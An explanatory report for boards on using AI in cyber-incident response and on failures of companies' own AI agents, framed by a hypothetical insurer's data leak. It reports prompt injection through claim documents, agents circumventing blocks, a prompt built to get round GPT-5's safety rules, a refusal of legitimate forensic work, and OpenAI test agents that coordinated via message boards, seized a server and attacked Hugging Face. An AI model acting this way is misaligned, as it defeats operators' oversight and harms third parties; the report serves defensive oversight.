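# AI Assistance for Corporate Risk Committees in Cyber Incidents and AI Agent Failures

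## What does a risk committee decide after a cyber incident or an agent failure?

A risk committee is the board committee that oversees a company's cyber and AI risk. In many companies, the audit committee does this work. The directors on the committee do not run the company's systems. When an attacker breaks into those systems or one of the company's AI agents does damage, managers handle the event and the committee oversees them. The committee asks what happened, tests the managers' plan and takes part in the few decisions too large for managers to make alone. Companies now use AI tools at several levels of this work, from searching the security team's logs to preparing the summary a director reads before an emergency call.

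In a hypothetical case, the security team of a listed home insurer finds at 7:40 on a Monday that 210,000 customer records were sent from its claims database to an unrecognised storage address over the weekend. The account that moved them belongs to the claims agent, an AI system that the insurer has used since spring to read claims, write to customers and send documents to repair firms. Three explanations fit the logs. A thief may have stolen the account's password and copied the records directly. Somebody may have hidden instructions in a document attached to a claim, and the agent may have followed them. Or the agent may have sent the records without being told to, as a shortcut in some task. The team expects to need two days to find out which happened, but by nine o'clock the chief executive wants to know whether to switch the agent off, which would delay about 4,000 claims a day, and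 the chair of the audit committee has asked for a call at noon.

### Hacker, agent or both

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. An assistant is an AI tool that helps managers or directors analyse an incident, compare options or draft papers. Today it is usually a language model with access to some company documents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with limited human supervision. For example, the insurer's claims agent can send a file without a person pressing a button. Both can use the same language model, but they differ in the surrounding software and the permissions the company grants. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA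 and CISA, includes the same parts in its definition of an agent, which requires at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools.

A cyber incident is an event that harms or endangers a company's information or systems, usually through unauthorised access. An agent failure occurs when an AI agent causes harm or breaches its limits at the company running it, through error, manipulation or uninstructed action. Manipulation is often done by prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats the text as an instruction. Containment stops an incident from spreading or continuing before anyone has removed its cause. Disabling the claims agent's account at eight o'clock would be containment, and the company would look for any planted document afterwards.

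The three agencies gave one kind of agent failure a name of its own in October 2026. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps humans in oversight. (The agencies write "SI control incident", for super intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the letters alone do not mark out an unusually able system.)

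The definition depends mainly on the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. In a footnote, the agencies count actions resulting from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. They also contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. Under these definitions, the insurer's three explanations are classified as follows.

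| Explanation for the missing records | Cyber incident? | Agent failure? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the account's stolen password | Yes | No | No |
| The agent followed instructions planted in a claim document | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent sent the records with nobody directing it | Yes, because outsiders may now hold confidential data | Yes | Yes, if the action was significant and broke the limits on its task |

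The insurer's next step depends on whether planted text caused the transfer. If it did, the insurer has to prevent outsiders' text from steering the agent. If nobody planted anything, the agent may do the same again on ordinary claims, and the case for restarting it is much weaker.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. He objects that the guide addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, while the companies harmed in recent incidents were doing neither. The criticism is fair for ordinary companies, because the agencies wrote mainly for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents and add only that the practices may also apply to deployers. A committee that asked to be briefed only on "control incidents" would not be told about an agent that emptied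 a database after a prompt injection. NIST's other work covers more types of incident. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists attacks on AI systems alongside harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to revise the institute's main incident guidance, with one part for cyber incidents involving AI and possibly another for other AI incidents.

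On Monday morning, nobody at the insurer knows which row of the table applies. From the first hour, the insurer can use triggers that depend on harm, such as the number of records lost or the hours of outage, but it may have to wait until Wednesday to use those that depend on cause.

### Who does what

The risk committee oversees the three groups that handle an incident and challenges their reasoning. It also sets limits in advance, which may be its most useful contribution. Responders (the security team and any outside specialists it calls in) establish which systems the incident touched and what data may have left. Executives decide on containment, because each way of stopping the incident also stops some of the business. The disclosure committee, a group of managers that decides what a listed company must tell investors, judges whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable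 investor would consider the facts important. If it is, the company must make a public filing in the United States within four business days of that decision.

The fifth edition of the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, published in 2026 by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), places much of the board's work before an incident. It advises directors to review the response plan every year and check that it specifies when managers must escalate, how the company determines materiality, and which roles belong to the board and which to management. Under the handbook's interpretation, the US disclosure rules presuppose that directors have already approved and tested those procedures.

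The committee should settle this early because automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, as participants in NIST's workshop warned, according to MeriTalk. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, software that enforces it automatically, and mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent. If the insurer's committee insisted on approving each shutdown, it would meet hours after the records had gone. In March, it can instead agree that the head of security may suspend any agent at once, and that an outage of more than, say, 48 hours comes to the committee.

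### The decisions that reach directors

A long shutdown is the most common candidate for a committee decision. An executive can stop the claims agent for an afternoon, but stopping it for three weeks means hiring people to process claims by hand or leaving customers without money for repairs. NACD recommends that boards ask in advance whether the company could withstand an extended outage. It also recommends that they learn each critical system's recovery time objective (how long the system may stay down) and recovery point objective (how much recent data the company can tolerate losing). Without those figures, directors have little basis for questioning a manager's assurance that three weeks is tolerable.

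If the thief then demands money, either management or the board may decide whether to pay. NACD treats who decides as a central governance question, and the handbook leaves the choice to each company as long as the escalation thresholds name one or the other. Even if directors don't make the final decision, they need to hear the reasons for it, the legal position (US sanctions law forbids payments to some groups) and the alternatives, such as restoring from backups. The handbook's sample policy discourages payment, allows for escalation when human safety or the company's survival is at risk, and requires managers to notify the board of any payment.

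The newest decision is whether to restart an agent. Frances Green, a lawyer who summarised the agencies' guide for the National Law Review, lists the conditions for a restart. The company rebuilds the agent from verified versions, checks that the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, and tests whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It then documents the decision and the remaining risk. The guide also calls for structured risk assessments, with a start or restart only when "leadership" is satisfied with the risk. Each company has to decide whether leadership means the chief executive or the risk committee, preferably before the business unit that owns the agent asks to restart it.

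Directors become involved in a disclosure decision when managers disagree about it. The insurer's general counsel may think the loss of 210,000 records is plainly material, while the finance chief wants to wait for the investigation. The risk committee asks what evidence each side relies on, what would change their minds and who is recording the reasoning, but it normally leaves the judgement to the disclosure committee. NACD reminds boards that facts often change during an incident, so the risk committee also needs to know when managers will review the question again.

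### Which committee holds the task

The audit committee usually oversees cyber risk. Pat Niemann of the accounting firm EY reports that 78% of the Fortune 100 companies in the firm's 2025 review gave it cybersecurity oversight. In the previous year's filings, EY counted 81%, up from 61% in 2018, while 13% disclosed oversight by a committee whose main business was risk. The pattern also holds beyond the largest companies. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) reports that audit committees have this role at 75% of S&P 500 companies.

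Committee responsibility for AI is less settled. About 40% of the companies in the 2025 review told investors that at least one committee oversaw AI, up from 11% the year before. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that the sample was 80 companies with filings up to July 2025 and puts the audit committee's share at 21%. These disclosures are voluntary, so a company that named no committee may still have one, or may leave AI to the full board. Niemann found that 48% mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight of risk. Even so, many large companies have an obvious committee to handle a hack but none for a misbehaving agent. Since nobody can tell which of the two caused an incident in its first hours, the simplest remedy is to give both to one committee, at least until the cause is known.

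### Four jobs for an assistant

An assistant could help with four parts of this work. One is reconstructing events. At the insurer, it would merge the records of the database, the login system and the agent's own steps into a single timeline, with each entry linked to its source log line. It would then list the evidence that would distinguish the three explanations. A login from an unfamiliar address would suggest a stolen password, while hidden text in a claim attachment that the agent opened four minutes before the transfer would suggest prompt injection.

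An assistant could also compare containment options. The insurer could suspend the agent, leave it running but block outgoing files, or take the whole claims database offline. The assistant could list what each option would stop, what it would break, how easily staff could reverse it and what evidence it might destroy.

An assistant could also work out the company's disclosure duties and list each deadline with the event that starts it. To do this, it would check where the customers live and what data the company lost against regulators' rules, contract terms and the notice clause in the cyber insurance policy. NACD already asks managers to keep a registry of such obligations across federal, state and foreign law, and counts state privacy laws in 19 US jurisdictions.

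The remaining job is to prepare or challenge the committee's reasoning. A director might ask for a two-page summary of a 60-page briefing, a list of the questions it leaves open, or the strongest case against management's view that no outsider was involved.

Some of these outputs are much easier to check than others. An analyst can check a timeline against the logs, and a lawyer can check a list of duties against the statutes. A comparison of containment options relies on forecasts, and the company will see only the outcome of the option it chooses. A challenge to the committee's reasoning has no reference answer, so a fluent but empty one is hard to spot.

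### Responders' tools and directors' tools

Responders use most of the AI in an incident. EY (2026) surveyed 500 senior security leaders, and 30% said they largely use AI agents to detect advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden for long periods), while 62% expected to do so in two years. The answers are self-reported, and EY advises companies on this kind of spending, so the forecast deserves more caution than the current figure. Responders' tools read raw logs and may act on systems directly, whereas a director's assistant typically works from board papers and whatever else the company lets it see.

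Directors therefore mostly see the output of the responders' AI secondhand. At the insurer, a detection tool might rate the stolen-password explanation as "likely" on thin evidence. An analyst copies the rating into a situation report, the head of security turns it into a slide, and by noon the committee reads as fact that a hacker took the records. If a director then gives the slides to an assistant, it can find a contradiction between two of them but not a log entry that was left out. Many directors are poorly placed to notice the gap. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 39% of the directors who would replace a colleague gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier.

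NACD wants boards to receive "direct, unfiltered reporting" from the head of security and the general counsel. If software has already ranked the evidence, their reports are still filtered, even when they go directly to the board. At noon, the chair of the insurer's audit committee should ask which statements on the slides came from a tool, and which of those a person has checked against the logs.

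## How well can AI establish what happened in a cyber incident?

In tests from 2026, AI systems followed up alerts well but often missed traces of an intrusion that had set off no alert, and they seldom gave a complete account of an attack. They still found far more than a conventional scanner, and analysts in two trials worked faster and more accurately with an AI tool. The insurer's team would therefore have good reason to use an assistant on Monday morning.

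### From an alert to a report

Security software produces an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. The alert is based on logs, the records that systems keep of logins, file transfers and other events. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which junior analysts sort the alerts and discard the false ones (triage), and more experienced colleagues investigate the rest.

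An assistant can do either job by working in a loop. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, for a tool they built at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. The language model receives a description of the incident, the evidence files and a question. It writes a plan, runs a command, reads the result and revises the plan, until it has an answer, gives up or runs out of turns. Errors can occur at every stage.

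At the insurer, the assistant might start from an alert about an unusually large transfer from the claims database on Saturday night. The alert covers only what one security product detected. If a thief had been copying records since Thursday, slowly enough to stay below the product's threshold, the assistant's account would begin two days late.

Next, the assistant forms a hypothesis, such as a stolen password, and uses it to choose which logs to open. A poor first guess can lead it to miss the evidence for a better one. Jajodia and colleagues found that models often focused on an obvious clue and neglected other lines of inquiry. Asked who had scanned a network for weak points, weaker models named the address that had sent the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of a scan, in which one machine tries many entry points in turn.

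To test the hypothesis, the assistant queries the logs. It might search for every login to the claims agent's account in the past 30 days. An empty list can mean that nobody logged in, but it could also mean that the account name was mistyped, the intruder deleted the entries, or the company never kept them.

A query can return more text than a model can read at once. The Concordia tool splits long results into pieces and has the model summarise each one, carrying each summary forward to the next piece. Without this step, GPT-4o could not finish 11 of 25 investigations. But a summary can leave out an important detail. GPT-5, which can read much longer texts, did slightly better without summaries on malicious files, but clearly worse without them on copies of a computer's memory, which produce very long output. The evidence may also contain a prompt injection.

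The assistant then decides whether to look for more evidence or stop. By this point, early mistakes have begun to affect later steps. If the model fails to extract a malicious PDF from recorded network traffic, it will also fail every later question about that PDF. Dependencies like this were the most common reason the two best models failed. When the researchers ran two models three times on the same tasks, the models did not always run the same commands, and a single bad command could change the outcome.

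Finally, the assistant writes its report. A language model writes guesses as fluently as findings, so a reader cannot tell from the prose alone which sentences are based on log entries.

### Most answers right, few investigations complete

Jajodia and colleagues used their tool to compare 11 models on 229 questions about 25 practice incidents from websites that train security analysts. Because solutions to these exercises are public, the researchers reworded the questions, renamed the files and removed hints. For example, they changed a question that implied a scan had taken place so that models first had to determine whether there was any sign of one.

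The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident correctly, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every answer right in 5.

The two results are compatible because incidents had about nine questions on average. A model that answers 82% of questions correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all nine right only about one time in six, or in roughly four or five incidents out of 25. Claude did somewhat better, probably because its mistakes clustered in the harder cases. A committee that hears of "82% accuracy" should expect most reports to contain at least one error.

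The type of error matters too. If a report marks a question as unanswered, the security team knows where to look next, but a wrong answer may lead the team to stop looking. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave up on fewer than 2% of questions and ran out of turns on about 5%, but it gave a confident wrong answer to more than 11%. For GPT-5, the share of confident wrong answers was about 15%.

Some of the weaker results concern questions that directors are likely to ask. Both leading models did very well on signs that an attacker had scanned a network. Claude correctly identified how the attacker first got in 71% of the time and GPT-5 67%, though the test had only about twenty such questions. At the insurer, this question is whether the attacker used a stolen password or a planted document.

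The comparison may overstate how well AI would do in a real incident, because each test incident came with a list of sensible questions that a real team would have to think of itself. It may also understate what current AI can do, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Sorting real incidents from false alarms

Before anyone investigates in depth, someone has to decide whether an incident has occurred. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested their own AI tool on this decision in *SIR-Bench*. They work for Amazon Web Services and also wrote the test, so Amazon has a commercial interest in a good result.

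The researchers took 129 patterns from Amazon's past security cases, with customer details removed, and replayed variations of them in test cloud accounts. In 475 of the resulting 794 cases, an attack had taken place. The other 319 were harmless activities that look like attacks, such as an administrator making a storage folder public on purpose. The tool recognised 97.1% of the attacks and missed 14. It dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases and flagged the other 85 as attacks.

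The share of a tool's flags that are real depends on the base rate, the proportion of alerts that come from real incidents, so a 97% detection rate does not mean that 97% of flags are real. For example, a company might receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. This mix is an assumption, and a company would need to use its own figure.

- Of the 50 real incidents, the tool flags 97.1%, or about 49.
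- Of the 950 false alerts, it fails to dismiss 26.6%, or about 253.
- It therefore raises about 302 flags, of which 49 are real. That is about 16%.

If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of false alerts that the tool flags, the share of flagged alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Only *p* varies between rows in the table below.

| Real incidents per 1,000 alerts | Real ones flagged | False ones flagged | Share of flags that are real |
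|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (assumed) | 10 | 263 | 4% |
| 50 (assumed) | 49 | 253 | 16% |
| 598 (the mix in SIR-Bench) | 581 | 107 | 84% |

The tool is still useful when only 16% of its flags are real incidents. Analysts have about 300 alerts to check instead of 1,000, and the tool misses only one or two real incidents. But if the insurer's directors see a slide that reads "a system with 97% detection has identified an intrusion", they should ask whether an analyst has confirmed it, because five out of six flags could be false.

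The 73.4% figure needs some caution because *SIR-Bench* also gives rejection rates for four kinds of alert, and their average, weighted by the number of cases, is about 69%. Using that rate lowers the share of flags in the example that are real to 14%. Begimher and colleagues compare their tool with human analysts, who they say typically detect 85–90% of real incidents and dismiss 70–80% of false ones. Those figures come from general operational data, and no analysts worked through the same 794 cases, so the test cannot show that the tool performs better than people.

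Other tools may raise fewer false alarms. In a separate exercise by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 dismissed all 80 false network alerts, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini dismissed 46. Those alerts came from public research collections and may have been easier to judge than a company's own. Small error rates matter when real incidents are rare. Dismissing all 80 alerts cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%, and at that rate the 950 false alerts would still produce about 29 false alarms alongside the 49 real ones.

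*SIR-Bench* also measured whether the tool had investigated at all, because a model can reach the right verdict by rewording the alert, which Begimher and colleagues call "alert parroting". They counted the relevant facts the tool found beyond the alert, such as which folders an intruder opened after stealing a key. The tool found an average of 5.67 per case. They put this at 41.9% of the facts their experts had listed, although their figures for the four kinds of alert average about 34%. Either way, the tool missed more than half of what a thorough investigation should have found, even though it nearly always recognised a real attack.

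Part of the reason was that the tool read only the log of actions in a cloud account, which does not record what programs do inside a server. In cases where somebody had run a malicious file on a server, it found 18% of the listed facts and dismissed fewer than half of the false alarms. A better model would not have solved this, because the evidence was not in the log.

### Intrusions that raise no alert

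*SIR-Bench* gave the tool an alert for every case. Real attackers also do things that trigger no alert, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *SecRespond* around such actions. They broke into ten cloud servers over a real network, then copied each server's disk. They gave 23 language models each copy and the alerts from a security product, and asked them to reconstruct the attack and write a repair plan. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had raised an alert. The rest had left changed files and settings on the disk.

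No model both found everything and planned a complete repair on any of the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on detection, with 79% of the available points. The test had 280 checkpoints, and most offered one point for finding a problem, one for citing evidence and one for linking the problem to the right cause. Every model scored lower on its repair plan than on detection.

The models did best on evidence that an alert pointed to. They averaged 75.4% on malicious programs, files and network connections, but 58.8% on persistence. Persistence is whatever an attacker installs to keep access after a restart or a clean-up, such as an extra login key or a scheduled task that reinstalls a deleted program. It can sit on a disk for weeks without doing anything suspicious, so an investigator has to search the whole machine to find it. The models tended to follow leads from the alerts and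 stop when those ran out.

On two of the servers, almost every model scored close to zero on searching thoroughly for persistence, the means an attacker leaves behind to keep access. The attacker had entered the easiest server through a flaw in Log4j so well known that the models readily recognised it. Even there, every model outside OpenAI's GPT family missed both a planted login key and a backdoor that ran whenever someone logged in.

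Missing part of an intrusion could be the most expensive kind of error for the insurer. The assistant correctly traces Saturday's transfer to a stolen password, the team changes the password, and the committee hears that the incident is over. If the thief also left a login key on the database server, he can use it to get back in on Wednesday.

Despite this weakness, the AI models outperformed a conventional scanner that Wang and colleagues ran on the same disks. The scanner, which compares files and settings with lists of known problems, scored 43.6% on malicious programs, files and connections, and 2.1% on persistence. The AI models scored higher on both, and by a very wide margin on persistence.

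Written instructions also helped, though not always. The researchers gave some models a general procedure that was based on the habits of experienced responders and gave no clues about the specific servers. With it, Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1 lost 12 points on one server and 11 on another, probably because it stopped looking once it had finished the steps in the procedure.

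Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which sells cloud services and develops the Qwen models included in the test. A competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored highest, which is some reassurance, though Qwen3.7 Max was only a point behind. Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7, marked the work. The researchers found little sign that any of the three favoured its own developer's models. A human expert who marked a sample of the same work without seeing the models' scores was within one point of them 98% of the time.

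Models also refused some of the work in two of these studies. Claude Opus 4.7 declined every attempt to investigate one server, where the attacker had released a self-spreading program, so its average covers only nine servers. GPT-5 triggered policy errors in the Concordia comparison and finished only when the researchers used a prompt designed to get around its safety rules. Investigating an attack can look a lot like preparing one, so a security team would want to know before an incident whether its assistant will examine the evidence.

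### What changes when analysts use the tools

In most companies, an analyst reads the tool's output before anyone acts on it. Two trials have measured how well people and tools work together, and the tools' makers had a stake in both.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as phishing (attempts to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file). Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. One group worked without the tool. Another saw the tool's verdicts and explanations, with the suspicious emails at the front of the queue. The third group had the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI system had chosen it.

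Analysts with the tool identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of malicious emails caught, rose by 77%. These figures assume analysts review only the emails the tool judges malicious, which is how the product normally works. About 83% of the speed gain came from this shorter queue, and the rest from the verdicts and explanations.

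The 6.5 figure also assumes that the tool makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the sample. He calculates a gain of about 3.1 times for a less accurate tool and a queue with more malicious emails.

To see what happens when the tool is wrong, Bono had to invent errors. He labelled several malicious emails "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the emails, while analysts without the tool missed 17%. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But when the tool wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

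Bono concludes that analysts do not need to review the emails the tool clears, since they would mostly agree with it. That makes sense for routine phishing reports, where analysts' time is scarce, but it is riskier in a serious incident. If people rarely catch what the tool misses, the company will miss nearly as much as the tool does, so somebody should check a sample of what it cleared without seeing its verdict.

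The other trial dealt with alerts that already needed a human investigator. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts with an AI tool finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the organisers randomly assigned 148 participants to use either a product from Dropzone AI or conventional tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other about a series of failed logins.

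The tool also seemed to help as people tired, which may matter as much as speed for a team that has been working since Saturday. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency*, analysts without the tool wrote reports that became 27% less detailed during the study, while those with it kept up their level of detail.

Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the project. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data and that the company did not influence the findings. Still, *SOC Analyst Fatigue* lists participants' "likelihood to recommend Dropzone AI" among the results, which is a marketing measure. More importantly, both exercises began with an alert. The trial supports using AI to investigate a known problem faster, but it did not test whether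 analysts would find a planted login key that had raised no alarm.

Analysts can also use a model without asking it for a verdict. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, studied ten months of use at the security firm eSentire, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT more than 3,000 questions. Analysts asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of these questions. Most of the rest were requests to explain technical data, analyse code or improve a text. An analyst who asks what a log entry means still has to reach his own conclusion. The model was an early one, and the study did not compare accuracy with and without it.

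### What to ask of an AI-written summary

By noon on Monday, the insurer's directors may have a one-page summary that an AI assistant drafted from the team's notes. It might read, "An external attacker used stolen credentials to export 210,000 customer records. There is no evidence of further access." Both sentences could be true, but the directors can't tell from the summary alone.

Risk committees should first ask what nobody has examined. "No evidence of further access" could mean that the team searched every server the account involved could reach, or only that the assistant investigated a single alert. The summary should list which systems, dates and types of log the investigation covered and which it did not, with a reason for each gap. The committee can then tell which gaps are permanent, such as logs the company never kept, and which the team will soon close.

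The directors also need to know which statements are inferences. The database log may directly record the transfer of 210,000 records, but the explanation that credentials were stolen may rest on a single login from an unfamiliar address. The summary should cite a log entry checked by a named analyst for each factual statement and label everything else as inference.

A team that has tested its explanation of an incident can usually name the evidence that would overturn it and say when it expects to have that evidence. If the team cannot, it may have looked only for evidence that supports its explanation.

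A better summary for the insurer would be slightly longer.

> An analyst has confirmed in the database log that the claims agent's account exported 210,000 customer records over the weekend. We think a thief had the account's password, because someone logged in from an unfamiliar address shortly before the transfer. We have not yet read the claim documents that the agent opened that night, and hidden instructions in one of them would change our explanation. We also have not searched the database server for other ways in. We expect to finish the documents by six this evening and the server by noon tomorrow.

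With this version, the chair can schedule the next call for shortly after six and knows not to let anyone describe the incident as a simple password theft before then.

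## What is different when the company's own AI agent fails?

Suppose the insurer's team finishes its search on Tuesday and finds no sign of a thief. The claims agent sent the 210,000 records through its own account, with permissions the insurer had given it. The team still has to find out why the agent sent them. Most methods for tracing an intruder are less helpful for this, because nothing in the login records is unusual.

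### Four kinds of agent failure

Agent failures fall into four groups, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | What it could look like at the insurer | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken action within the agent's permissions | The agent may send bulk files to repair firms and picks the wrong recipient | Narrow the permissions, or have a person approve bulk transfers |
| Manipulation by an outsider | A claim document contains hidden instructions to export the records | Find the planted text and stop documents from triggering exports |
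| Uninstructed action beyond the task | The insurer's software blocks a transfer, and the agent finds a way round the block | Enforce the limit outside the agent, and check other agents that use the same model |
| A fault in the surrounding software or configuration | An update replaces the address of the backup store with a wrong one | Correct the software or setting |

A company that picks the wrong row can spend a lot of money without stopping the leak. If an update changed the storage address, replacing the model won't help, because the new one will send files to the same wrong place. If a planted document misdirected the agent, correcting the address helps only until another document names a different one.

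*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes finer distinctions, listing three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from the way an organisation integrates a system). It warns that remedies aimed only at the model could miss the last two. This gives the insurer a reason to examine permissions and settings before blaming the model.

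Old statistics are a poor guide to the most likely cause of a failure. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop, includes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. But few systems of that period read strangers' documents and then acted on them, as the claims agent does, and companies may be slower to publicise attacks than malfunctions.

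The causes also overlap, as a dispute over an outage at Amazon shows. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system used by Amazon's cloud customers had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to it. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected because of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools, which Amazon said had not affected a customer-facing service.

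Both accounts of the December outage could be true, since the tool may have made a bad choice and a bad setting may have let it take effect. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in emphasising the setting. Tighter access controls would be sensible on either account, because they also limit the damage from the next bad choice. A risk committee will probably learn more by asking which controls would have prevented an outage than by asking whether "the AI" was at fault.

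### Why the logs may not show the cause

All four failures can leave the same entry in the insurer's database log, showing that an account with permission to export records exported them. The team may have only that entry to work from on Monday morning.

NIST discussed this problem with more than 400 people at a workshop on 14 May 2026 and summarised the discussion in Internal Report 8621. The report collects participants' experience and recommendations, which help identify problems, but it does not test any of the solutions. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour. They wanted companies to record more of what happens between an agent's input and its action, and to manage agents' accounts and permissions more strictly.

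If 50 copies of the claims agent run at once under one account, the database log cannot show which copy sent the records or which claim it was working on. The insurer could start by giving each copy a separate identity, or at least attaching a claim number to every action.

The team might then try to repeat the failure by giving the agent the same documents. Participants noted that this may not work, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Suppose the agent leaks records in one of every 50 runs on a particular claim. The chance of no leak in ten test runs is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The team would need about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the leak. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, and even 149 would prove little if the vendor had updated the model since Saturday.

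The vendor may also hold the records needed to settle the matter. Model developers, resellers and cloud providers can each control technical logs, and the workshop's participants recommended contracts with audit rights, incident notices and commitments to supply evidence. Without such terms, the insurer has to rely on voluntary cooperation to get the logs while facing its own deadlines.

Keeping more records also creates a privacy risk. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool-use records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The claims agent's records would include customers' bank details and photographs of their homes, so a complete archive would be another target for thieves. The insurer needs to decide in advance how long to keep the archive and who can open it.

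If the team asks the agent why it sent the files, the agent would generate a new explanation from whatever records it can access, and that explanation might have little to do with what caused the transfer. The team should check it against logs that the agent has no permission to change, such as the storage provider's own. Even the automatic transcript of an agent's actions can be wrong, as investigators found after an incident in July 2026.

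### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, not using them in an ordinary business deployment. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

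OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server, asking for a missing file |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a test whose agents are using the server as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
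| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing with a rebuilt server; agents reach the internet and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
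| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day as OpenAI's. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay for their work, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their text.

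OpenAI traced the attack to its own test nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended. Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI sooner. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not at first know which model had powered the attack.

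On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer worried about its own data. The connection emerged three days later, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. The match between the two companies' evidence convinced them because it did not depend on anything an agent had written about itself.

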